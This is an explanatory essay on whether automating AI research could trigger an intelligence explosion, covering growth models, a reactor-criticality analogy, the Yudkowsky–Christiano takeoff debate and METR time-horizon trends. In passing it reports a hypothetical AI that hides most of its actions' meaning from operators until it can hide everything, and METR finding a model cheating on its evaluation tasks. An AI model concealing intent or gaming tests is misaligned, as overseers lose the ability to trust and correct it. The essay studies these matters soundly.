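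In AI research, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they find. To see what this does to growth, suppose that the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once rises in proportion to A^q. When the workforce reaches that limit, p becomes

1 + qλ − β.

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, p is still 1.3 if q is 1, because the limit rises as fast as the workforce. If q is 0.8, p drops to 1.14, and growth still accelerates, but more slowly. If q is 0.625, p is exactly 1, and growth is exponential. These match the three cases Trammell distinguishes.

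We can learn little about q from past data. Trammell thinks a lack of ways to coordinate researchers has seldom limited progress, because researchers themselves have usually been scarce. Full automation could change that quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ.

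AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but there would still be a limit. Progress could also speed up without more researchers if each one became more intelligent. Greater variety would help too, because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving different-sized teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping and how much that point rises with better coordination tools.

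### Growth spurts

Even if better AI speeds up research today, it may do so only for some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In their example of a system whose computing cost has two parts, let A1 and A2 be the efficiencies of the two processes involved. Overall efficiency A then follows

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

AI can improve A2 but not A1. At first, the second process might account for nearly all of the cost, so improving it improves the whole system almost as much. The table starts with a total cost of 100.

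| Cost of the process AI can improve | Cost of the other process | Overall efficiency | Share of cost AI can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 1 | 98% |
| 48 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.3 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 47.6 | 5% |

Let s be the share in the last column. A 1 percent gain in A2 raises A by only s percent, so gains in A2 improve the whole system less as s falls. The feedback also weakens, because smaller gains in A mean smaller gains in the AI that does the research. In the earlier example, the elasticities were 0.5 for the direct effect of existing techniques and 0.8 for the path through AI. With those values, the total elasticity is close to 1.3 when s is close to 1, and growth accelerates. But the growth rate of A stops rising once s has fallen to about 0.83, when A is about eight times its starting level. After that, A keeps increasing at a falling growth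 rate and never exceeds 50 times its starting level.

The first three doublings of this process would look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Its total elasticity, correctly measured, would be above 1, and its growth rate would be rising. Only someone who knew about the other 2 percent of the cost would expect it to stop.

AI may stall on one process and later learn to improve it, which would start another spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures. Some of the easier tasks also leave little room for improvement. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, improving them can at most double their speed.

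Training data could also lag behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research partly works this way too, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, getting the answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

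### Narrow and broad ability

The feedback requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow ability from the broad ability to do other useful work, and only the narrow kind appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster with little effect on most of the economy. Broad ability would accelerate too only if it kept benefiting as algorithms improved. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, and AI might likewise surpass people at improving algorithms but lack the data to surpass them at other practical work. In that case, broad ability might stop benefiting from better algorithms.

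Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check, such as software development and much of mathematics, while messier fields progress slowly. This narrowness may also stop the feedback, since an AI that excels at raising benchmark scores might never find the major breakthroughs that further progress depends on.

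But the separation might not last. A system that only searches for better training methods could discover one that lets models learn new skills from very few examples, or keep learning after release. Cunningham and colleagues note that such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

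## Whether there is a threshold to watch for

Reactor operators can work out where the critical point lies before they reach it, as Fermi did in Chicago. If AI laboratories could do the same, they would know that a self-amplifying process was approaching. But researchers disagree about whether AI research has a critical point worth watching for.

### How a reactor shows that it is close to critical

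Suppose a small source adds 100 neutrons to a subcritical reactor in every generation. The population rises until each generation loses as many neutrons as the source adds, and it settles at 100/(1 − k).

| k | Settled population | Generations needed to get within 1 percent of it, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 459 |

Halving the gap between k and 1 doubles the settled population. In a DOE example, raising k from 0.9901 to 0.9950 raises the detector's count rate from 42 to 83 per second.

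Operators plot the inverse of the count rate, much as Fermi did with the counts from his layers. The inverse is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero at the critical point. Operators seldom know the source's strength, so they plot the starting count rate divided by the current one. The table gives another example from DOE, in which an operator withdraws a control rod. The last column shows where a straight line through the two latest points would reach zero.

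| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Starting count ÷ current count | Predicted critical position (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The operator already has a good forecast of the critical position when the rod is less than halfway there and the count has not yet doubled. The first forecast, however, is far too high. An operator who trusted it and pulled the rod out to 15 inches would have gone well past the critical point. Lab notes from Budapest's technical university, BME (2020), include a rule that guards against this error when students load fuel. After each extrapolation, they add only a small fraction of the estimated fuel still needed.

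The method also requires k to stay constant long enough for the population to settle, as it did in Chicago after each pull of the rod. Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that Fermi pointed out in advance where on the chart the trace would level off.

Suppose instead that k starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.001 each generation without a pause. After 100 generations the reactor is critical, but its population is only about four times what it was at the start. A settled population of that size would mean a k of 0.975, so the operator would think the reactor was still below critical. The faster k rises, the larger this error becomes. If AI research raises its own k, nobody can hold k constant while measuring it.

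### The argument over "k > 1"

Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that self-improving AI might give little warning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In their debate, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed but thought the interval might be a month or an hour. He said there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one, and he saw "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001.

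That gap grows with the number of generations. Two populations that start equal, one with each k, differ by 22 percent after 100 generations and by a factor of nearly 500 million after 10,000. In a uranium pile, with delayed neutrons included, 10,000 generations take about 15 minutes. If a cycle of AI research takes six months, 10,000 cycles take 5,000 years. A k slightly above 1 would therefore hardly matter to AI research on any timescale that people plan for. An abrupt change would require a large jump in k, much shorter cycles, or both.

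Christiano rejected the threshold view in 2022. As he understood it, early AI systems can improve some parts of their own design. They make quick gains at first, but the gains dwindle because the systems still depend on parts that people designed. Eventually AI can improve enough of the design that each gain leads to larger ones without human help. Progress then becomes much faster than anything people achieved, and a single innovation might be enough to cross the threshold.

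Christiano replied that "k>1" is not a key threshold. He expected k to exceed 1, with increasing returns, well before takeoff, while progress was still slow by human standards but gradually speeding up. Improving AI is one job among many, so he saw no reason why AI should become good at it much earlier than at other jobs. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. AI would take over some parts of that research while people still contributed to others, so the acceleration would take years.

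If he is right, the speed of a takeoff can be estimated beforehand from how fast AI is improving under human researchers. In the 2021 debate he sketched a case in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. He also argued that a system able to transform itself in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could do so in a month, so the slower system would have taken off first.

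Yudkowsky objected that a predecessor can have nearly all of a later system's technology but almost none of its effect. He said that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees are biologically very similar to humans but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

The two sides partly meant different things by k. In the nuclear sense, computing passed a k of 1 generations ago, and nothing dramatic followed. The total elasticity of AI research may still be below 1, so it could still cross that threshold. Christiano's reply leaves open how fast things would change after that.

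### Other candidates for a threshold

Christiano was responding to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked. They had already conceded in that post that AI might do drastic things before it does much to improve itself. In his reply to Christiano, Soares went further and said that he or Yudkowsky had probably been conflating the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds.

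Soares cared about whichever threshold AI reached first. One candidate was gaining whatever humans have that chimpanzees lack. Another was the point at which a system can usefully redesign itself, and there might be others that nobody had foreseen. He thought self-improvement might well be the first threshold for a system with a small, clean design. But deep learning produces large, opaque systems, which may be as hard for an AI to understand as they are for people.

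Others in the discussion pointed out that humans never evolved separate abilities for astrophysics and biochemistry, yet developed all the sciences within a few centuries. An AI that became able to do one science might likewise become able to do the rest. Christiano had earlier answered such arguments by saying that AI developers, unlike evolution, select for usefulness, so he expected them to find a weak and expensive form of general ability early and improve it in steps. Both sides rely on the single case of human evolution, a very different process from AI research.

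If Soares is right, a laboratory could measure the feedback in AI research perfectly and still miss the change that mattered most. Behavior could also change abruptly while ability grows smoothly. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It expects them to catch it if it acts, so it does nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. Christiano allowed for one abrupt case, in which people refuse to use capable AI for AI research, then change their minds, and the whole effect arrives at once.

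The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed watching for the "crossover," after which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than outside work does. In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, Grace imagines that Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, this saves them 0.05 percent of their working time, and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback exists from the beginning, but no one would notice it until Google's products took over much more of its employees' work.

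Crossover also differs from criticality. In a subcritical reactor with a steady source, fission supplies a share k of the neutrons in each generation, so it overtakes the source when k passes 0.5. At that point, the neutron population is only twice what the source would provide alone.

Forethought reports that some analysts place the critical threshold at AI systems that can automate all of AI research. That milestone is easier to recognize, but it need not coincide with the critical point. In Jones's equation, acceleration can begin well before full automation or not happen at all.

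### A crossing that nobody would notice

Burtsev's model does have an exact critical point, where the reproduction number R (the strength of AI's feedback on research divided by the rate at which research gets harder) equals 1. But progress doesn't jump there. When R is close to 1, the earlier equation for the growth rate μ of a small lead, in which vs is the wear from rising difficulty and T the feedback delay, reduces to

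μ ≈ vs(R − 1)/(1 + vsRT).

The growth rate of a lead passes smoothly through zero as R passes 1. If vs is 1 per year and the delay is half a year, a lead halves in about ten years when R is 0.9 and doubles in about eleven when R is 1.1. After one year, a 10 percent lead becomes 9.3 percent in the first case and 10.7 percent in the second. Ordinary differences between laboratories would easily hide changes this small.

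The growth rate of a neutron population also passes smoothly through zero. The change looks abrupt in a pile because the neutrons go through hundreds of generations every minute.

Burtsev illustrates the consequences with four scenarios and a baseline without feedback. Capability runs from 0, where AI is today, to 1, the limit of the current approach to research. The first threshold, at 0.5, marks broad competence, and the second, at 0.8, marks performance far beyond that. Research gets harder as capability approaches the limit. At the start, half of AI's potential help reaches the next system, and this share rises toward 100 percent. The scenarios differ only in the potential strength of the feedback. The values of R below follow from his formula.

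| Scenario | R at the start | Highest R | Years to first threshold | Years from first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 53 |
| Weak supercriticality | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 12 |
| Transient takeoff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev assumed these parameters rather than estimating them from data. He set the baseline so that AI reaches the first threshold in 2050, in line with recent surveys of experts.

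In the model's smooth-scaling scenario, feedback shortens the interval between the thresholds by 19 years, even though R never gets near 1.

In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, well before the first threshold. If the half-year delay is left out, this takes four or five years, and the pace of progress increases by less than 2 percent over that time. Without feedback, the pace would have fallen by about half. The feedback mostly offsets this slowdown, so an observer would see almost perfectly steady progress. If the feedback were slightly weaker and R peaked just below 1, the curve would look nearly the same.

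So a process can be self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also accelerate without self-amplification, since more chips and researchers speed it up without changing R. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how reasoning models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025, partly because they reasoned better and partly because developers gave them much longer to think about each question. At first it was hard to tell how much each had contributed. Thinking for longer improves the answers without any feedback from AI to AI research.

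In principle, Burtsev's equation for small leads allows an AI version of the inverse-count plot. Suppose a laboratory gains an extra team that adds a fixed amount to its capability every year. Rising difficulty shrinks the lead this creates and AI feedback rebuilds it, so the lead settles at a size proportional to 1/(1 − R). This is the reactor formula with R in place of k. A laboratory could measure the settled lead at several values of R, plot the inverses and extrapolate to zero.

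But the lead would take far too long to settle. With the values above, it takes about ten years to close half the gap to its settled size when R is 0.9, and about a century when R is 0.99. R would change long before then, and the reading would be wrong in the same way as one from a reactor whose k keeps rising.

A laboratory that measured only its own feedback could also miss a critical point in the field as a whole. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements and another 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. In Burtsev's scenario of an open research community, every participant is below the critical point alone, and the two capability thresholds are 2.8 years apart. In his scenario of closed laboratories, the thresholds are 6.1 years apart, even though the laboratories put in more research effort.

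The model also allows the sudden tipping point that Christiano rejected. In the weak scenario, R has fallen to about 0.75 by the first threshold. If a new type of AI architecture then doubled the limit on capability, R would jump to about 2.2 and progress would immediately become more than twice as fast. No one could have predicted this jump by measuring R before the discovery.

### What has happened since the debate

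In the 2021 debate, Christiano made several forecasts that could be checked before any takeoff. He expected coding assistants to become useful in small steps. He thought OpenAI's Codex might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. He also expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars and bid up the prices of what the industry needs. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to prevent AI from having such large economic effects. But he would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or leaped ahead in two.

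Christiano's view has been more accurate on investment. Technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and their demand has raised the price of some chips, while people still direct most AI research. Coding assistants improved through many intermediate versions, as he expected, though their revenue has grown much faster than he guessed. He was wrong to expect competition to erode Nvidia's profit margins on AI chips quickly, and that is weak evidence against his assumption that nobody can stay far ahead in a crowded industry.

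The clearest result in Yudkowsky's favor came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. An OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost the bet.

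This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it may seem. Yudkowsky also gave a gold medal less than even odds, so the result favors his view over Christiano's by a factor of only about two. Christiano had said beforehand that the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate.

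In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the OpenAI researcher who announced the result described it as the latest in a series of steps, from problems that take top humans about 0.1 minutes to problems that take them 1, 10 and then 100 minutes. The people who built the model saw a regular progression in an achievement that surprised a careful forecaster from 2022.

None of this settles the dispute, partly because Yudkowsky's view allows years of ordinary progress before a sudden change. Better evidence would be how much value AI produces in other fields when it first doubles the pace of AI research. Christiano predicted in 2022 that similar systems would by then produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and probably about a trillion. If AI were still of little use outside AI research at that point, that would be strong evidence against his view.

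He also expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, so this prediction can't be tested yet.

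## What growth curves reveal, and how much time they leave

Even if AI research has no threshold that anyone could see coming, its growth curve might still give a warning. Early hyperbolic growth looks much like exponential growth, but each doubling takes less time than the one before. A forecaster can easily calculate when the curve would reach infinity from how quickly the doubling times shrink, but small measurement errors can move that date by years.

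### The time left

If the next doubling on a hyperbolic curve takes a time D, the time left before the singularity is the total length of all the doublings still to come,

D/(1 − 2^(−(p−1))).

Assuming the next doubling takes six months, the table shows this time and how long A takes to double ten times (about a thousandfold increase).

| p | Months to the singularity | Months to a thousandfold rise |
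|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 60 |
| 1.05 | 176 | 52 |
| 1.1 | 90 | 45 |
| 1.2 | 46 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |

If p is really 1.1 and a forecaster estimates it at 1.2, the predicted singularity comes more than three and a half years too early, while the predicted thousandfold rise comes only ten months too early. The predicted date of a large but finite rise is therefore much more reliable than that of the singularity, and for most purposes it is also more useful. Even with no acceleration, a thousandfold rise would take only five years.

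An error of 0.1 in p is easy to make. Suppose one doubling takes 6.9 months and the next takes 6. Their ratio gives a p of 1.2, which means about 40 months are left. If each measurement could be wrong by 10 percent, p could be anything from 0.9 to 1.5, and the time left could be as short as 13 months or unlimited.

More data points help. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose plotting the logarithm of the pace of improvement, dA/dt, against the logarithm of the level, A. When dA/dt = cA^p, this plot is a straight line with slope p. They also prove that if the pace stays at or above cA^p, with p above 1, A diverges no later than t*, the date from the hyperbolic solution. But the proof requires the pace to stay that high at every level A will ever reach, and data cover only the levels it has already passed.

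### Plotting the inverse growth rate

There is also a way to estimate the date without knowing p. On a hyperbolic curve the growth rate g satisfies

1/g = (p − 1)(t* − t).

So 1/g plotted against time is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. The plot is flat if growth is exponential and rises if growth is slowing.

Suppose something grows by 5 percent a month, and a year later by 6 percent a month. The inverse growth rate has fallen from 20 months to 16.7, and at that pace will reach zero in another five years. If the later rate was actually 5.5 percent, it would take ten years.

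Two points are also too few to show whether the inverse growth rate is falling in a straight line. In an example from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth rises from 10 percent a month to 20, then 30, and so on, but never diverges. The inverse rates for the first three months are 10, 5 and 3.3 months. In month 2, a line through the latest two points reaches zero in month 3. In month 3, the new line reaches zero in month 5, and by month 7 the predicted date is month 13. A predicted date that keeps receding like this suggests that growth is accelerating too slowly to diverge.

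Geologists have used this kind of plot for decades. In *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions* (1988), Barry Voight built on the observation that rock under load often deforms faster and faster before it breaks, because each crack shifts more of the load onto the rock that is still intact. If R is the rate of cracking or movement and dR/dt = cR², then 1/R falls to zero in a straight line, and the rock fails at about the time it reaches zero. An observatory can therefore plot the inverse of the number of small earthquakes a day and extend the line to zero to estimate when the rock will fail. Voight's equation also allows exponents other than 2, but the plot is then curved.

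The method often looked good when geologists applied it to past eruptions. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) wrote that nobody had formally evaluated it. They tested it on simulated data, laboratory experiments with slowly failing rock, and records from volcanoes, and found its forecasts biased and imprecise. The usual way of fitting a straight line assumes that all the points have errors of similar size, but taking the inverse greatly magnifies the errors in the early, low counts. For example, a count of 4 earthquakes a day with a random error of 2 gives an inverse between 0.17 and 0.5, while a count of 40 with an error of 6 gives one between 0.022 and 0.029. Bell and colleagues got better forecasts by fitting the accelerating rates directly, with a statistical model that allows for how such counts vary.

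In those tests, everyone knew that the rock had failed. A forecaster working in real time also sees accelerations that die away.

### World population

World population is the best historical test, because it followed a hyperbola for a very long time and then stopped. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal Science. They fitted a formula to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

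N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a p of about 2.01. The formula goes to infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, and the authors gave a margin of error of about five and a half years. When that day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. Each actual growth rate is an average over the ten years centered on the date.

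| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

World population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years after the paper came out, and fell below it in the mid-1990s. Someone who looked only at the totals in 1990 would have thought the forecast slightly too low.

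The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year, and by the late 1970s it was below the formula's rate. On a plot of the inverse of the growth rate, the line turned upward about three decades before the totals dropped below the formula. The totals lagged because they are the sum of all past growth, and the unusually fast growth of the 1960s had put them ahead of the formula.

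But nothing in the 1960 curve showed that the peak was only a few years away. The break was visible in the growth rate soon after it happened, but not before.

Kremer's mechanism, a loop from population to ideas to food and back to population, would have been a better guide than the curve. He found supporting evidence in regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, those with more land, and so more people at the outset, generally had better technology and denser populations. His model also allows for the break, because once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children as they grow richer. After 1970, ideas and technology kept advancing, but extra output no longer led to extra people.

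### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the closest thing AI has to a population record. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's chance of success against task length, and finds the length where the curve crosses 50 percent. In March 2025, METR compared several trends with the record since 2019, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

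The doubling time has become shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's current figure of 129 days for the whole period since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158.

If the doubling time had kept falling by 50 days a year, as it did between 2024 and 2025, it would reach zero in early 2028. A single switch to faster exponential growth around 2024 would explain the same figures about as well. Only the 2026 data can distinguish these explanations, and those data are the least reliable. The table gives Metavert's figures for recent models, with 95 percent intervals. The last column shows the length of tasks that a model completes four times out of five.

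| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 186 (96–402) |

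From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 50 percent horizon nearly doubled twice in five months, a doubling time of about 80 days. But the uncertainty intervals for the two models allow anything from a slight fall to a twentyfold rise. That range overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because METR tests both models on the same tasks, so the two estimates share some errors. GPT-5.4 is no better than GPT-5.2, so the apparent speedup comes entirely from one company's models.

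METR is running out of long enough tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite take people 16 hours or more, and it calls measurements above that length unreliable. Cheating also complicates the measurements. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. Compared with Mythos Preview about eleven weeks earlier, the first figure is a decline, the second implies a doubling every five or six weeks, and the third implies a doubling in less than three weeks. METR did not consider any of the three horizon estimates robust.

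*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Estimates of how long people take on the tasks are also uncertain, though this matters less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times, including those from failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

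Another reason to be careful about the speedup in 2024 is that some of it may come from the scale used to measure time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. By Metavert's account, the best models passed through this easy stretch during 2024. The scale can't explain the later climb from about half an hour in late 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, which is five doublings in roughly a year and a half, all above the easy stretch.

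### Forecasts with shrinking doublings

The best-known forecast of this type is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Its timeline model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. On such a curve, the time left before the horizon becomes infinite is always ten times the length of the next doubling. If the next doubling takes four months, 40 months remain.

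AI 2027's projection for the 80 percent horizon was too high in its first year. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A reader replied that AI 2027 had projected 4 hours for the end of that year, and doubted that any model would get there in time. The best model in December, GPT-5.2, reached only 66 minutes. Mythos Preview reached about 3 hours in April 2026, so progress was by then at least four months behind the projection.

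Forecasts that assumed steady exponential growth have erred the other way, by being too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50 percent horizon of any model by the end of the year. Extending the trend from 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. If the 17.4-hour estimate for Mythos Preview were right and the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would reach about 70 hours by the end of the year, which METR's task suite could not measure.

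AI 2027's forecast of research speed has been more accurate than its forecast of the time horizon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI is already speeding up AI research roughly twofold, several months ahead of the scenario. If both comparisons are right, AI became useful to researchers at a shorter time horizon than the scenario assumed. Forecasting the time horizon would then be a poor way to predict how much AI feeds back into its own development.

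Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the AI 2027 scenario with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the scenario's horizons are more than 100 times as long as the ones he derives from those reports. Much of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real research is messier. A constant gap would also leave the doubling time unchanged. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted, so the gap is widening. This is stronger evidence against the scenario than the size of the gap, though it covers only four months at one company.

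The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The new model's first forecasts put full automation of coding a few years later than the old model had, but it still allows successive doublings of the time horizon to get easier.

### A bend in the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen faster lately. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 points, just behind the leaders (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), above the trend among earlier reasoning models.

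Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which also covers models it has not released. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company studying this and other internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that progress has sped up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the published figures. The index has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

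If capability is the exponential of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a steeper line means a higher growth rate. The inverse-rate method then gives a date. The midpoints of the two periods are about fifteen and a half months apart, and if growth became f times as fast between them, the line reaches zero

15.5/(f − 1) months

after the later midpoint, which is April 2026.

| Growth since October 2025, relative to before | Date at which the line reaches zero |
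|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2039 |
| 1.4 times | mid-2029 |
| 1.5 times | late 2028 |
| 1.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2.8 times | around the end of 2026 |

These dates are not forecasts, because a line through any two doubling times will reach zero at some date if the later one is shorter. A single bend in the curve is equally compatible with a one-time change to a faster exponential, which never diverges. METR would need data from at least a third period, and preferably several, to see whether the growth rate keeps rising.

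Even the shape of the bend is disputed. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. With that slope, the line would reach zero in 2028, about eight months later than under METR's main estimate.

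Bot Mutiny also reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the older scores were too low, the earlier slope and the ratio of 1.9 could also be wrong.

### More chips and staff

A laboratory can bend its growth curve upward by adding staff and chips at a faster rate than before, so a bend does not show that AI caused it. Steady growth in inputs would not bend the curve, because in Jones's equation it produces only steady progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Such rapid but steady growth would not by itself explain a bend in late 2025.

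One laboratory's inputs can still grow faster than the industry's. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the finished models. He uses a model in which

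pace of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If research compute also doubles, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI alone accounts for 46 percent of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the increase at Anthropic is below 50 percent.

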